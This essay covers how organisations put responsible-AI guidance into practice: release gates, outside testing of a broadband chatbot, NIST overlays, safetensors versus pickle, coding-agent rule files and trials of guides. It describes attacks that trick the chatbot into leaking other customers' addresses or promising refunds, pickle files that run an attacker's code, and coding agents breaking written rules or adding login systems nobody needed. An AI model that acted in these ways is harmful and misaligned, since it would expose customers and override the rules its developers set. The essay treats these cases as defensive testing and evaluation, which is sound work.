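In another CSET publication, Mina Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl organised about 40 frameworks for responsible AI into a matrix to help people choose among them, according to the Computing Community Consortium. The matrix is built around two groups of users, the teams that develop and produce AI systems and the teams that govern them. It helps readers pick a document, whereas the search methods in the 2026 guide help them find the parts of a single document that apply to them.

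Specialists have much less to read. A human resources manager who reads only the workforce level has 22 steps to consider instead of 235. A finance officer has three, on assessing resources, identifying constraints and allocating the budget. All three come before implementation, so she might not learn from them that the project will also need money for testing, monitoring and repairs, and whoever runs the project should tell her.

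Compliance officers probably benefit most from the codes. If a customer asks how the company meets a particular recommendation in the harmonised framework, the officer can search for its code and find the steps and teams involved. Codes such as "TO.2" are useful only if the company has adopted the framework.

The stages and cross-references should suit project leads, who need to know what comes next and whom to involve. But project leads are also the readers most likely to have trouble with the missing forward references and the shared ownership, because they have to follow one task through many steps. A board member may need only the overview table and the short introductions to each stage.

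Apart from the counts, these judgements are conjecture based on the guide's layout. Crichton and colleagues list the kinds of practitioners who might use each search method, but they don't describe a trial with any of those practitioners. Human resources managers may prefer to ask a colleague, and project leads may find 19 stages more confusing than helpful.

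## Putting guidance into existing processes and default settings

A project lead who finds 19 stages confusing can pick the few steps that matter for her chatbot and add each one to a form, meeting or piece of software that her colleagues already use.

An existing process such as a release meeting has a date, people who must attend and a manager who notices if it doesn't happen. A new instruction to test for prompt injection before every release has none of these and relies on somebody's memory. If that person remembers nine times out of ten, the company has about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of testing all 12 of a year's releases. Memory matters much less if nobody can submit the release form without entering the test result. The test then also needs no separate approval, which helps staff who lack the authority to start new work.

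This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Deng and colleagues call for responsible AI measures that are part of real workflows, and identify the lack of measures tailored to daily work as a main barrier, but they base this mostly on interviews. Adding a step to an existing process also won't help if people already neglect that process.

### Seven places to attach a step

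The table shows how the broadband company could attach guidance to seven processes. The entries are illustrative, but the team names come from the CSET guide, which has steps for most of these processes. A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong, with an owner for each.

| Existing process | What the guidance adds | Who acts | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The chatbot may read only the logged-in customer's account | Product, Privacy | A numbered requirement that testers can refer to |
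| Purchasing contract | The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, and shares its test results | Supply Chain, Legal | A signed clause |
| Risk register | An entry for prompt injection, with a date for the next review | Risk | The entry and its past versions |
| Code review | A question about which data the new code lets the chatbot reach | A developer who didn't write the code | A comment and an approval, stored with the code |
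| Release gate | Results of attacks on the chatbot | Product, with Risk able to block | A signed decision and any exceptions |
| Incident response | Instructions for switching the chatbot off, and the name of someone who may do so at night | Cybersecurity | A log of what happened and when |
| Audit | A comparison of a few releases with their records | Compliance | Findings, with deadlines for repairs |

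The contract is the most urgent of these, because the company has far more bargaining power before it signs. Audit depends on the other six, since an auditor can't check a test that left no record. Incident response can improve all the others. If a customer tricks the chatbot into promising a refund, the company can add that trick to its tests and the missing rule to its requirements.

Code review is becoming a less reliable place to put guidance. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir et al., 2026) cites figures showing that the share of proposed code changes on GitHub that began as an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, and that 58.2% of agent-written changes in popular projects received no explicit review. Questions on a review form don't help when nobody reviews the change, so a company that uses coding agents should turn as many of them as it can into automatic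 tests.

Generic checklists need rewriting before they fit any of these places. Deng and colleagues find that toolkits and guidelines are often a poor fit for a particular product, industry or stage of development. For example, a company that uses a model to shortlist job applicants could replace the item "Check for bias" on a fairness checklist with "Before the shortlist goes to human resources, the data scientist on duty compares the shares of qualified men and women on it and saves the result." The team then knows when to do the check, who does it and what to record. But a team that rewrites its own checklist can also delete inconvenient items, so somebody outside the team should approve deletions.

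Each question added to a form also leaves less time for the others. A reviewer will probably think about each question if there are three, but tick all the boxes without thinking if there are 40. A company that adds a question should look for an old one to remove.

### From a sentence to a release gate

Adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is a good example because it is easy to recommend but hard to define. Crichton and colleagues write that before approving a system, an organisation must "test the performance, capabilities, and vulnerabilities of the system". The broadband company can agree with this without knowing how much testing is enough.

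To test its chatbot, the company first has to decide what an attacker would want. Two likely goals are another customer's account details and a promise of a refund that the company doesn't owe. The head of cybersecurity takes charge of the test and gets a budget for two testers who didn't build the chatbot.

The testers work on a copy of the system with 100 invented customers, each with a unique false address. A short program searches every conversation for addresses that don't belong to the logged-in customer. This makes leaks easy to count, and no real customer is at risk. The program would miss an address that the chatbot has translated or spelled backwards, so the testers also read a sample of the conversations.

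The pass condition for leaks is that two testers, working for 20 hours each and free to change their methods, fail to obtain a single address. A time limit is better than a fixed list of attacks, because real attackers adapt. If a skilled attacker needs m hours on average to find a way in, and is equally likely to find it in any hour, then

chance that the chatbot passes a test of T hours = e^(−T/m)

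With 40 hours of testing, the chance of missing a weakness is about 2% if it takes ten hours to find on average, 37% if it takes 40 hours, and 82% if it takes 200 hours. Passing is therefore good evidence that the chatbot has no weaknesses that are easy to find, but little evidence about harder ones. A company with more to lose would pay for a longer test.

Refunds can have a less strict condition because staff can correct a false promise. The company allows the chatbot to make at most six false promises in 300 attempts.

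The release form records the results along with the model version, the chatbot's instructions and the databases it can reach, because the results apply only to that combination. When any part changes, a program repeats every attack that has ever worked, which takes an hour. The human testers return twice a year and before the chatbot gets access to anything new.

Suppose the testers obtain no addresses but get nine refund promises, and the launch is two days away. Without an exception procedure, somebody will probably delay the launch over a minor fault or quietly change the limit to ten. An exception procedure lets the product manager ask the head of Risk for a written exception, though never for leaked addresses. The exception must state the failed condition, the reason for launching anyway, a temporary protection (the chatbot passes all refund requests to staff), the person who will fix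 the fault and an expiry date. If nobody has fixed the fault by then, staff keep handling refund requests until the chatbot passes a new test.

The expiry date matters because exceptions accumulate. Once numbers have settled,

open exceptions = exceptions granted per month × average months until they close

A company that grants two exceptions a month and closes each one after three months has six open at any time. If it never closes them, it has 24 open after a year, and the release gate no longer has much effect.

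### NIST's overlays

Organisations with an established security programme could attach AI guidance to their catalogue of controls, such as NIST's SP 800-53. One control in SP 800-53, AC-06 ("least privilege"), limits people and programs to the access they need. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls chosen according to how much damage a system's failure would do. An overlay adapts a baseline to particular circumstances, and NIST (2026) is writing a series of overlays for AI.

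NIST starts with its own list of known attacks on AI systems and matches each attack to controls that counter it. It then marks the controls organisations should already have under the "moderate" baseline and adapts the control text to AI. In the draft entry for AC-06, for example, NIST marks the control as already in the baseline and adds guidance to work out the minimum access for models and data pipelines as well as for people.

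An outline from January 2026 shows that NIST would add explanations to all 11 sample controls and recommended settings to one, on vulnerability scanning, but no new requirements. If the finished overlays are similar, security teams will have few new rules to learn. NIST is considering 48 more controls, including output filtering, penetration testing (hired attacks on a system) and differential privacy. If it adds them, security staff could find these techniques in a catalogue they already use, without searching the research literature.

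The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST postponed the draft to April–June 2026. That outline was still the newest document on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026. It covers only predictive AI, using the examples of forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The volume on generative AI comes later, so the broadband company has no overlay for its chatbot yet. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

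The outline also assumes that an organisation has a risk management process and has put the whole moderate baseline in place. A bank may have done both, but the online shop hasn't. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to reconsider it.

### Changing the default

When the safer setting is the default, only the software's makers have to find the technique, evaluate it and build it in. Everyone else benefits without having to act on advice, until they switch the setting off.

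The format of model files is a well-measured example. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows when it loads the file. These instructions can call functions by name, so a file that looks like a model can run an attacker's commands as soon as somebody loads it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) notes that people have publicised this danger since 2011. Researchers have since found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or let an attacker control the user's computer.

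In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, a header that describes the data, and then the numbers that make up the model. It can't contain instructions, so it can't store everything a pickle file can.

Hugging Face also built a tool that converts a model to the safetensors format and sends the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept with a click. This is halfway between advice and a default. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model collections that were older than the format and still active in 2024. It found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these were owners accepting the tool's proposal rather than converting the files themselves.

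Most owners ignored the proposals, however. Of the more than 43,000 that Casey and colleagues collected, owners had accepted 13.9% by August 2024, and 83.5% were still open. The accepted share rose to 30.6% among proposals made in 2024. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many owners received proposals they hadn't asked for. Some owners who discussed their proposals worried that conversion had damaged the model, and a few reported corrupted files or worse performance. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93% of the proposals they made.

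Of the collections that adopted the safe safetensors format, 98.7% also kept their old, dangerous files. This is convenient for people with older software, but someone who loads an old file gets no protection from the new one.

Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of collections with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files, and 21% contained nothing else. Pickle-only collections had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular models. These figures are more than a year old and may have improved. In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts the most widely used software for building models (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

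PyTorch has also changed how it opens the old files. Since version 2.6, its default has been to block any function that isn't on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only model collections and found that 84.6% would load under this rule. Users of those models got the protection without learning what pickle is.

The other 15.4% of collections contained at least one model that wouldn't load, and these collections had almost 80 million downloads a month. PyTorch lets users approve more functions, but they have to work out which ones are safe. Some software libraries, including flair, a tool for analysing text, avoid the problem by switching the protection off. People who load models through flair may never learn that the protection existed.

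A safe default therefore also needs a good exception procedure. Kellas and colleagues built a tool that examines a library's code and lists the functions its models need. In their test, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. People whose harmless models are among the fifth that it blocked still have a reason to turn it off.

### Rule files for coding agents

AI agents that write code can read guidance too. Developers put instructions in a text file, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agent reads it at the start of each session. A company could write its security rules once in this file and have them apply to all the code the agent produces, provided the agent follows them.

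Project CodeGuard is a ready-made set of such rules. Cisco released it in October 2025 and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI. In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Bartlett, who works at Cisco, reports an experiment in which GPT-5 did 2,717 programming tasks both with and without access to 22 of the rules. One task was to decode data sent by a user. Without the rules, the model used pickle, a format that can run code when it is decoded, and with them it chose a format that can't.

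Other researchers have tested different wordings. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. Guo and colleagues gave three agents OWASP's 218 secure coding principles, then tried a single relevant principle rewritten for the kind of code in question. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five older models with a general instruction to follow security best practices.

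| Study | What the model received | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | 22 CodeGuard rules | Warnings from code scanners | 415 | 264 |
| Andročec | A paragraph of specific requirements | Scanner warnings per application | 100 (index) | 65 |
| Guo and colleagues | All 218 OWASP principles | Working code that failed a security test | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | One principle, rewritten for the kind of code | Working code that failed a security test | 27.5% | 16.7% |
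| *Broken by Default* | A general instruction | Vulnerable code | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The drop from 27.5% to 24.2% could be chance. Selecting only the relevant OWASP principles didn't help measurably either, although the principles directly addressed 70% of the vulnerabilities. The agents seem to have trouble working out what a general principle requires in specific code, and people who read guidance have the same difficulty.

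Specific wording could plausibly explain much of the pattern in the table. The paragraph Andročec used names particular protections, such as methods for storing passwords. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so they can't establish whether wording is the cause. A scanner warning isn't necessarily a real vulnerability, and Bartlett reports no test of whether the code still worked. Cisco also has an interest in a good result, and the experiment offered the rules as a tool the model could consult, not as a file it always reads.

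Rules can also have unwanted effects. Andročec found that the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications declared. Its instructions included secure logins, so the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell by almost half, but warnings about known faults in outside packages rose. A human team that follows a generic checklist can also add safeguards for things its project doesn't have.

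Guo and colleagues got their best results by revising the rules after the agents' own failures. They kept a revision only if new runs showed it made the code more secure without breaking much that worked. Agents that had fixed a vulnerability still repeated the same type of mistake in a new session 26.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% with the revised rules. A company could similarly add a rule after each security fault and test whether it helps. However, all three agents in this comparison ran on the same model, and the tasks were short Python problems.

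An agent can break a written rule, even one containing the word "never", but Claude Code also has settings that block an action before the agent can take it. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, found 870 security rules, and checked whether a built-in setting could enforce each one. Only about 4–16% had a matching setting, depending on how closely the setting had to fit the rule. A setting can enforce "Never run npm publish", which forbids the agent to release a software package, but not "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the software would have to recognise a secret. The search missed about a third of the rules in the files, so these figures apply only to the rules it found.

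Both sentences look the same in the file, and nothing shows the developer which one the software can enforce. Yan didn't examine whether developers had switched on the available settings. A team can sort its own rules in an hour or two. It should replace rules with settings where it can, write automatic checks for others where possible (a program can search new code for passwords), and rely on the agent's judgement only for the rest.

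### When the law requires it

NIST makes clear that its overlays are voluntary, and a company can drop most of its internal steps whenever it likes. But lawmakers can make a step compulsory, or require a result and accept a recognised guide as one way to show compliance. They can also require an outside audit, so that someone who doesn't answer to the product manager reads the records. A large customer can demand the same things in a contract.

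Penalties change the calculation for the person who decides. The product manager who rejected a $40,000 safety check did so because only $10,000 of the harm it would prevent fell on the product team. Let P be the penalty for skipping the check and d the chance of being caught. The check is now worthwhile to the manager if

a × r × H + d × P > C

A $500,000 penalty charged to the team, with a 10% chance of being caught, raises the left side from $10,000 to $60,000, so the manager approves the check. The penalty works only if the regulator can tell a real check from a signed form. If a $1,000 form satisfies the regulator equally well, the manager will save $39,000 by filling it in instead.

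Legal duties are easiest to enforce when anyone can see whether people have complied. On 29 September 2026, an executive order told US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Three weeks later, NIST had renamed its overlay project and changed the wording throughout the page, but the overdue drafts were still missing. That is understandable, because renaming a project is far less work than writing an overlay. But a company can also easily satisfy a law requiring a risk assessment by producing a document, whatever it contains.

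Deng and colleagues want lawmakers to write rules that companies can carry out, and to care more about whether people take real responsibility than whether they followed a procedure. They also point out that a law can have an effect before it applies, because companies hire and train people when they expect one.

### Ticked boxes and small companies

The strongest reason to distrust all these processes is that people can produce the records without doing the work. A tester in a hurry can run ten old attacks and write "passed". The release form then does harm, because managers believe the chatbot has withstood an attack.

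A company can check whether its release gate works by counting how often it stops a release. If a proper test would fail one release in ten, the chance that 40 releases in a row pass is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. An unbroken record could mean that developers now fix everything before the test, but the company should find out. A more direct method is to plant a known fault in a test copy of the chatbot without telling the testers. If they pass it, the company learns that its test missed the fault, without putting customers at risk.

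The cost of testing is a more serious objection for small organisations. At $150 an hour, the 40-hour adversarial test costs $6,000. For the broadband company, which has 600,000 conversations a year, that is one cent per conversation. For a shop with 6,000 conversations a year, it is a dollar per conversation, which may be more than the chatbot saves. Small firms also lack the processes into which guidance could be put, since a shop with one developer has no risk register, audit or release meeting.

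Crichton and colleagues suggest that an organisation first assess its readiness with a maturity model, a questionnaire that shows how developed its practices are. They point to standalone models from OWASP, MITRE and others. They advise less mature organisations to choose simple applications and rely on outside suppliers. This also saves money, because a supplier can spread the cost of a test over thousands of customers.

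Safe defaults probably help small firms most, because they require almost no effort from the user. But a shop's supplier can't know which customer placed which order, so the shop still has to test that part itself.

Its developer does have one process she never skips, the script that puts new code online. She can add a test that logs in as one invented customer, asks for another invented customer's address in ten different ways, and stops the script if the address appears. Writing the test might take her an afternoon. She should also schedule it to run every night, because the supplier can change the model even when she hasn't changed her code.

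## Testing whether guides work and keeping them current

Each morning, the shop's developer can check whether her chatbot gave away an address overnight. The people whose guide she followed can't tell from this whether the guide helped, because she might have written the same test without it. To find out, they would have to compare organisations that had the guide with similar ones that didn't, and decide beforehand what counts as help.

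### From reading to less harm

A guide can have four effects: people read it, they change what they do, their AI system becomes safer, and fewer people come to harm. The table shows what each would mean for the broadband company.

| Effect | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People read the guide | The project lead reads the step on release criteria | Page visits, or a short quiz |
| Behaviour changes | The company writes its conditions before it sees any test results | Dated records |
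| The system becomes safer | Attackers find fewer ways into other customers' accounts | Tests by outsiders |
| Harm falls | Fewer customers have their data exposed | Incident reports and complaints |

A guide can achieve one of these effects and still fail at the next. The company may read about release criteria and never write any, or write conditions so lenient that every chatbot passes. It may fix a weakness that no attacker would have found, which makes the chatbot safer without reducing harm. Harm is the hardest effect to measure, because incidents are rare and have many causes. Most evidence on AI guidance is about reading and behaviour.

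Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people test tools such as software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. They found 243 candidates in late 2022, removed those that were unavailable or weren't tools, and picked 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. In the 37 publications about these tools, most of the testing was about whether people could use them. Only four publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and two of those reported early studies of effectiveness, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops.

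Usability tests are worth running because they find problems that a tool's makers need to know about. In one test, almost half of the participants couldn't work out from the tool alone what a model had done. But a tool can be easy to use and still not change what people do at work. In a typical test, one person uses the tool alone on a public dataset, such as US census data from 1994. At work, the same person might need a manager's permission to spend time on the tool, and colleagues willing to act on the result. One study represented teamwork by giving participants a colleague's analysis and telling them that the decision was theirs to make.

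Berman and colleagues also object that testers judge tools by how well they fit into existing work, when many of the tools were made because that work isn't good enough. The same objection can apply to guidance built into existing processes. For example, a question that everyone can answer in five seconds fits easily into a release meeting but may have no effect.

Tests of written guidelines have been similar. In 2019, Microsoft condensed 168 potential guidelines for AI products into 18 and asked practitioners whether these were clear and applicable. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that, of Apple, Google and Microsoft, only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its guidelines. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) put 22 guidelines into an interactive tool and tested it with 14 employees of one technology company. A study of this size can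 show that a sentence is confusing, but not that products became safer.

### What readers do with a guide

Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 users of Google's People + AI Guidebook for *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*. The guidebook contains advice, examples and worksheets for designing AI products, on subjects such as explaining a model's output and recovering from its errors. The interviewees were mostly designers and product managers, from 23 teams at 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google.

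Many people used the guidebook to teach. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 colleagues, and others turned its chapters into internal courses. Some also cited it to win arguments, because engineers and data scientists took a recommendation more seriously when it had a published source. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidance, using Google's as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. One designer found even medical examples too general and needed ones from medical imaging.

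Counting page visits would miss much of this influence, because people who hear the talk may never open the guidebook. It would also include readers who opened the guidebook once and forgot it.

Most interviewees remembered using the guidebook to influence a product decision, which is evidence that it changed their behaviour, though it relies on their memory. They also tended to think it had improved their products, but several had trouble measuring the improvement. One wanted to know how other teams decide what is "good enough" to launch.

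Yildirim and colleagues weren't trying to measure the guidebook's effect on products, and their interviews couldn't have measured it. They recruited only people who had experience with the guidebook, and probably heard from few who had tried it and given up. Two of the researchers had helped develop guidelines of this kind, though they didn't conduct the interviews.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

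Only two of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed involved a controlled experiment. An older experiment from software engineering, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that their new company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code.

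They all then responded to 11 dilemmas, such as whether to copy data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home or stay late at the office. The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

This result is discouraging for people who write principles, but the experiment had several limitations. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, 47 of the 56 professionals who didn't see the code chose to stay late anyway. The groups were also small. In a dilemma about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it picked the same option, but with about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence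 that the code has no dramatic effect, but it could still have a modest one.

The experiment also measured what people said they would do, without the pressure of a deadline or an impatient manager. At work, a code might have even less influence. A guide that names a team and a test might do better than a code of principles, but this experiment can't show that.

Another dilemma resembled the scandal in which Volkswagen's software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real consequences may influence developers. The students weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it would be easy to test two versions of a guide, one with accounts of real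 incidents and one without.

### What happened in operating theatres

Surgery has much better data on whether a short set of instructions reduces harm. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of a 19-item checklist meant to improve communication within the surgical team and make care more consistent. The study ran from October 2007 to September 2008 in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers compared patients treated before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist, and followed them in hospital for up to 30 days.

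The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, and deaths fell by 47%, according to *Surgical checklists*. The researchers also tracked six safety measures during care, so they had evidence about behaviour as well as harm.

After these results, the UK and Canada made such checklists mandatory. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared patients in Ontario before and after hospitals adopted them. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the study covered about 109,000 patients before adoption and 106,000 after, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

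The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than 47%. If 1% of patients had died before the checklist (an invented rate), any observed fall in that rate of more than about 8% would have been statistically significant with this many patients.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already good. If staff already carry out a check in 95% of operations, a checklist can add it only to the other 5%. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a 500-bed hospital in Chile, found that patients' odds of dying were almost 30% lower after the hospital adopted the checklist. The researchers suggest that checklists may help most where care falls short of high standards, as they believe it did in their own hospital.

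Hospitals may also have adopted the checklist without really using it. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports incomplete use that varied between surgical specialties. Incomplete use could account for Ontario's result only if it was extreme. If the checklist prevents 47% of deaths when a team uses it properly and none otherwise, proper use in a third of operations would reduce deaths by about 16%, twice the reduction the study needed. Teams also don't have to complete every item to benefit. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a study of 11,151 patients in which staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of them, and deaths still fell significantly.

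The original estimate could also have been too high. A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, including any extra care that staff took because researchers were watching. The Ontario and Chilean studies have the same weakness, though it could have hidden a real benefit as easily as produced a false one. The eight hospitals also took part in a programme to introduce the checklist, while a hospital that is simply required to use it may do little more than hand out the form.

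These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the before-and-after figures how much each contributed. Guide writers can still learn that a promising result in a few places may not hold after a rollout to everyone. No one has yet run a study like either of the two studies on AI guidance.

### A trial of an AI safety guide

Suppose the writers of a guide want to know whether it makes chatbots safer. They recruit 40 teams, each at a different company and each expecting to release ten updates in the next year. They give the guide to 20 teams chosen at random, and the other 20 keep using their existing documents. Those 20 get the guide at the end of the year, which should make it easier to recruit companies that would otherwise mind being in the second group.

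Researchers testing a guide assign whole teams to receive it or go without, because colleagues share what they read and a team that has read the guide can't forget it for every other release. They use teams from different companies to keep the guide from spreading to teams that aren't supposed to have it.

Outside testers then spend a fixed number of hours attacking a copy of each release that contains invented customer records. A release fails if they obtain another customer's record. The testers don't know which teams have the guide, and the writers publish the definition of failure before the trial begins so that they can't later choose whichever measure makes their guide look best. The writers also collect page visits and dated records. If teams read the guide but change nothing, they may lack authority or time, rather than a better text. If teams follow the steps and their chatbots still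 fail, the steps are probably wrong.

The analysis has to count every team in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the team never opened the guide. Comparing only the teams that followed the guide with everyone else would mix up the effect of the guide with the effect of being conscientious. Including teams that don't follow the guide makes the average effect smaller. If the guide cuts failures by 30 percentage points in teams that follow it, and half the teams assigned to it do, the average is 15 points. A government deciding whether to promote the guide needs that average, while a company determined to follow it would be more interested in the 30-point effect.

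The trial has 400 releases, but they don't provide 400 independent pieces of information, because ten releases by the same team tend to resemble each other. Let m be the number of releases per team and ρ the correlation between releases by the same team, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the useful size of the trial:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

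With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 400 releases provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. If half of the releases fail without the guide, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate to 28%, but it could easily miss a smaller improvement. If the guide made no difference, researchers who ignored the similarity would still find a "significant" effect about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

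Recruiting more teams helps more than testing more releases.

| Teams | Releases per team | Releases tested | Equivalent independent releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 86 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 167 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 222 |

At ten hours per release and $150 an hour, testing 400 releases would cost $600,000. Testing only three releases per team would cost $180,000 and provide 60% as much information. With 40 teams and ρ = 0.2, no number of releases could provide more information than 200 independent ones.

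The trial measures safety rather than harm because harm is too rare. If one release in 200 led to an incident that hurt a customer, and the guide halved that rate, researchers would need about 19,000 independent releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Surgeons can measure harm directly because complications are common. In the eight hospitals, 11% of patients had complications before the checklist was introduced. For AI, researchers will probably have to rely on incident records and judgement to link fewer successful attacks to less harm.

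If an organisation won't agree to a random draw, researchers could compare how failure rates change over the same period in teams that adopt the guide and teams that don't. If failures fall from 50% to 30% in the first group and from 50% to 40% in the second, only 10 of the 20 percentage points are plausibly due to the guide. This is better than a before-and-after comparison, but the teams that chose the guide may have been about to improve anyway.

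Testing is also difficult because, as Berman and colleagues point out, experiments usually assume that the thing being tested stays the same, while software tools keep changing. Guide writers can freeze one edition for the trial. But if they learn halfway through that a step is dangerous, they should correct it for everyone and accept that the results will be harder to interpret.

### How quickly a guide goes out of date

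Crichton and colleagues expect their more detailed advice to change quickly. Nobody has measured how fast the steps in their guide go out of date, but an invented rate shows what is at stake. If 20% of the 232 steps became outdated each year, then

steps that still hold after t years = 232 × 0.8ᵗ

About 148 of the 232 steps would still hold after two years, and 76 after five. The 84 that had failed after two years would look the same as the others, so someone who picked ten steps at random then would have about a 1% chance of avoiding all the outdated ones.

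A single rate is too simple, because principles last longer than technical details. The ACM did not revise its 1992 code of ethics until 2018. Suppose that 132 of the guide's steps are general and 5% of them go out of date each year, while 100 are technical and 40% go out of date each year. The guide still loses 20% of its steps in the first year, as it would with a single rate. After five years, 110 steps still hold instead of 76, but only eight of the 110 are technical. A reader could still rely on most of the advice about responsibilities and approvals, but on almost none of the advice about filters.

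### Fixed reports, editions and continuous updates

A publisher can leave a guide as it is, issue new editions, or revise it continuously. OWASP publishes its lists of security risks in editions. Some medical panels review a guideline continuously and update individual recommendations when an important new trial appears.

| | Fixed report | Numbered editions | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
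| Cost to the publisher | Ends with publication | A burst of work for each edition | Permanent staff |
| Responsibility | Lapses unless somebody takes it on | A team that reconvenes for each edition | A standing panel |
| Stability for users | The text never changes, but the advice gets worse | Changes come at known times | Any recommendation may change at any time |

If checking and repairing one step takes two hours, a full review of all 232 steps takes 464 hours. At the invented 20% rate, a review every two years takes an average of 232 hours a year and leaves an average of 19% of the steps out of date. A yearly review takes 464 hours and reduces that average to 10%. A review every three months reduces it to 3% but takes 1,856 hours a year, about as much as a full-time employee works. Checking the 100 technical steps every three months and the other 132 every two years would take 932 hours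 a year, about half as much, and most of that time would go to the steps that need it.

Each change also makes work for users. A customer's contract may require the broadband company to follow the guide, and an auditor has to know which text applied on the day of a release. Editions make this easy because the contract can name one. A continuously updated guide can offer nearly the same stability if it keeps every past version and dates every change. But some changes shouldn't wait for the next edition. If a recommended filter turns out to leak the messages it checks, users need to know within the week.

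Numbered editions with urgent corrections in between seem the best choice for most AI guides. Continuous review makes more sense in medicine, where panels have a steady supply of new trials to grade. AI has few such trials, so a standing panel would mostly respond to new attacks and incidents. That would be useful for a guide's technical steps, but hardly necessary for advice such as writing down who approves a release.

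Someone has to be responsible for updating a guide, whatever its format. Four of the five safety benchmark developers interviewed by Li and colleagues had never updated their benchmarks, and guide writers could easily do the same. Li and colleagues also note that benchmarks lack the version numbers that software libraries have, as well as the notices that warn users when a part is no longer supported. A guide could adopt both with little effort. Each step would show when it was last checked and who is responsible for it. An outdated step would stay on the page with a note explaining why the writers withdrew it, so that people who had already followed it would find out.

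When Google revises its guidebook, the 11 teams that adapted it into their own guidance don't automatically get the changes. An in-house guide should therefore record which edition each step came from, and one employee should check the guide against each new edition.

Because guides go out of date, there is also a limit to what a trial can usefully test. If the result is published 18 months after the guide's first release, about 28% of the guide's steps will be out of date by then, at the same invented rate. Researchers would do better to use long trials for questions that stay relevant, such as whether naming a team for each step gets more of the steps done. They can test the technical steps much faster, for example by running last month's attacks against a chatbot with and without the recommended filter.
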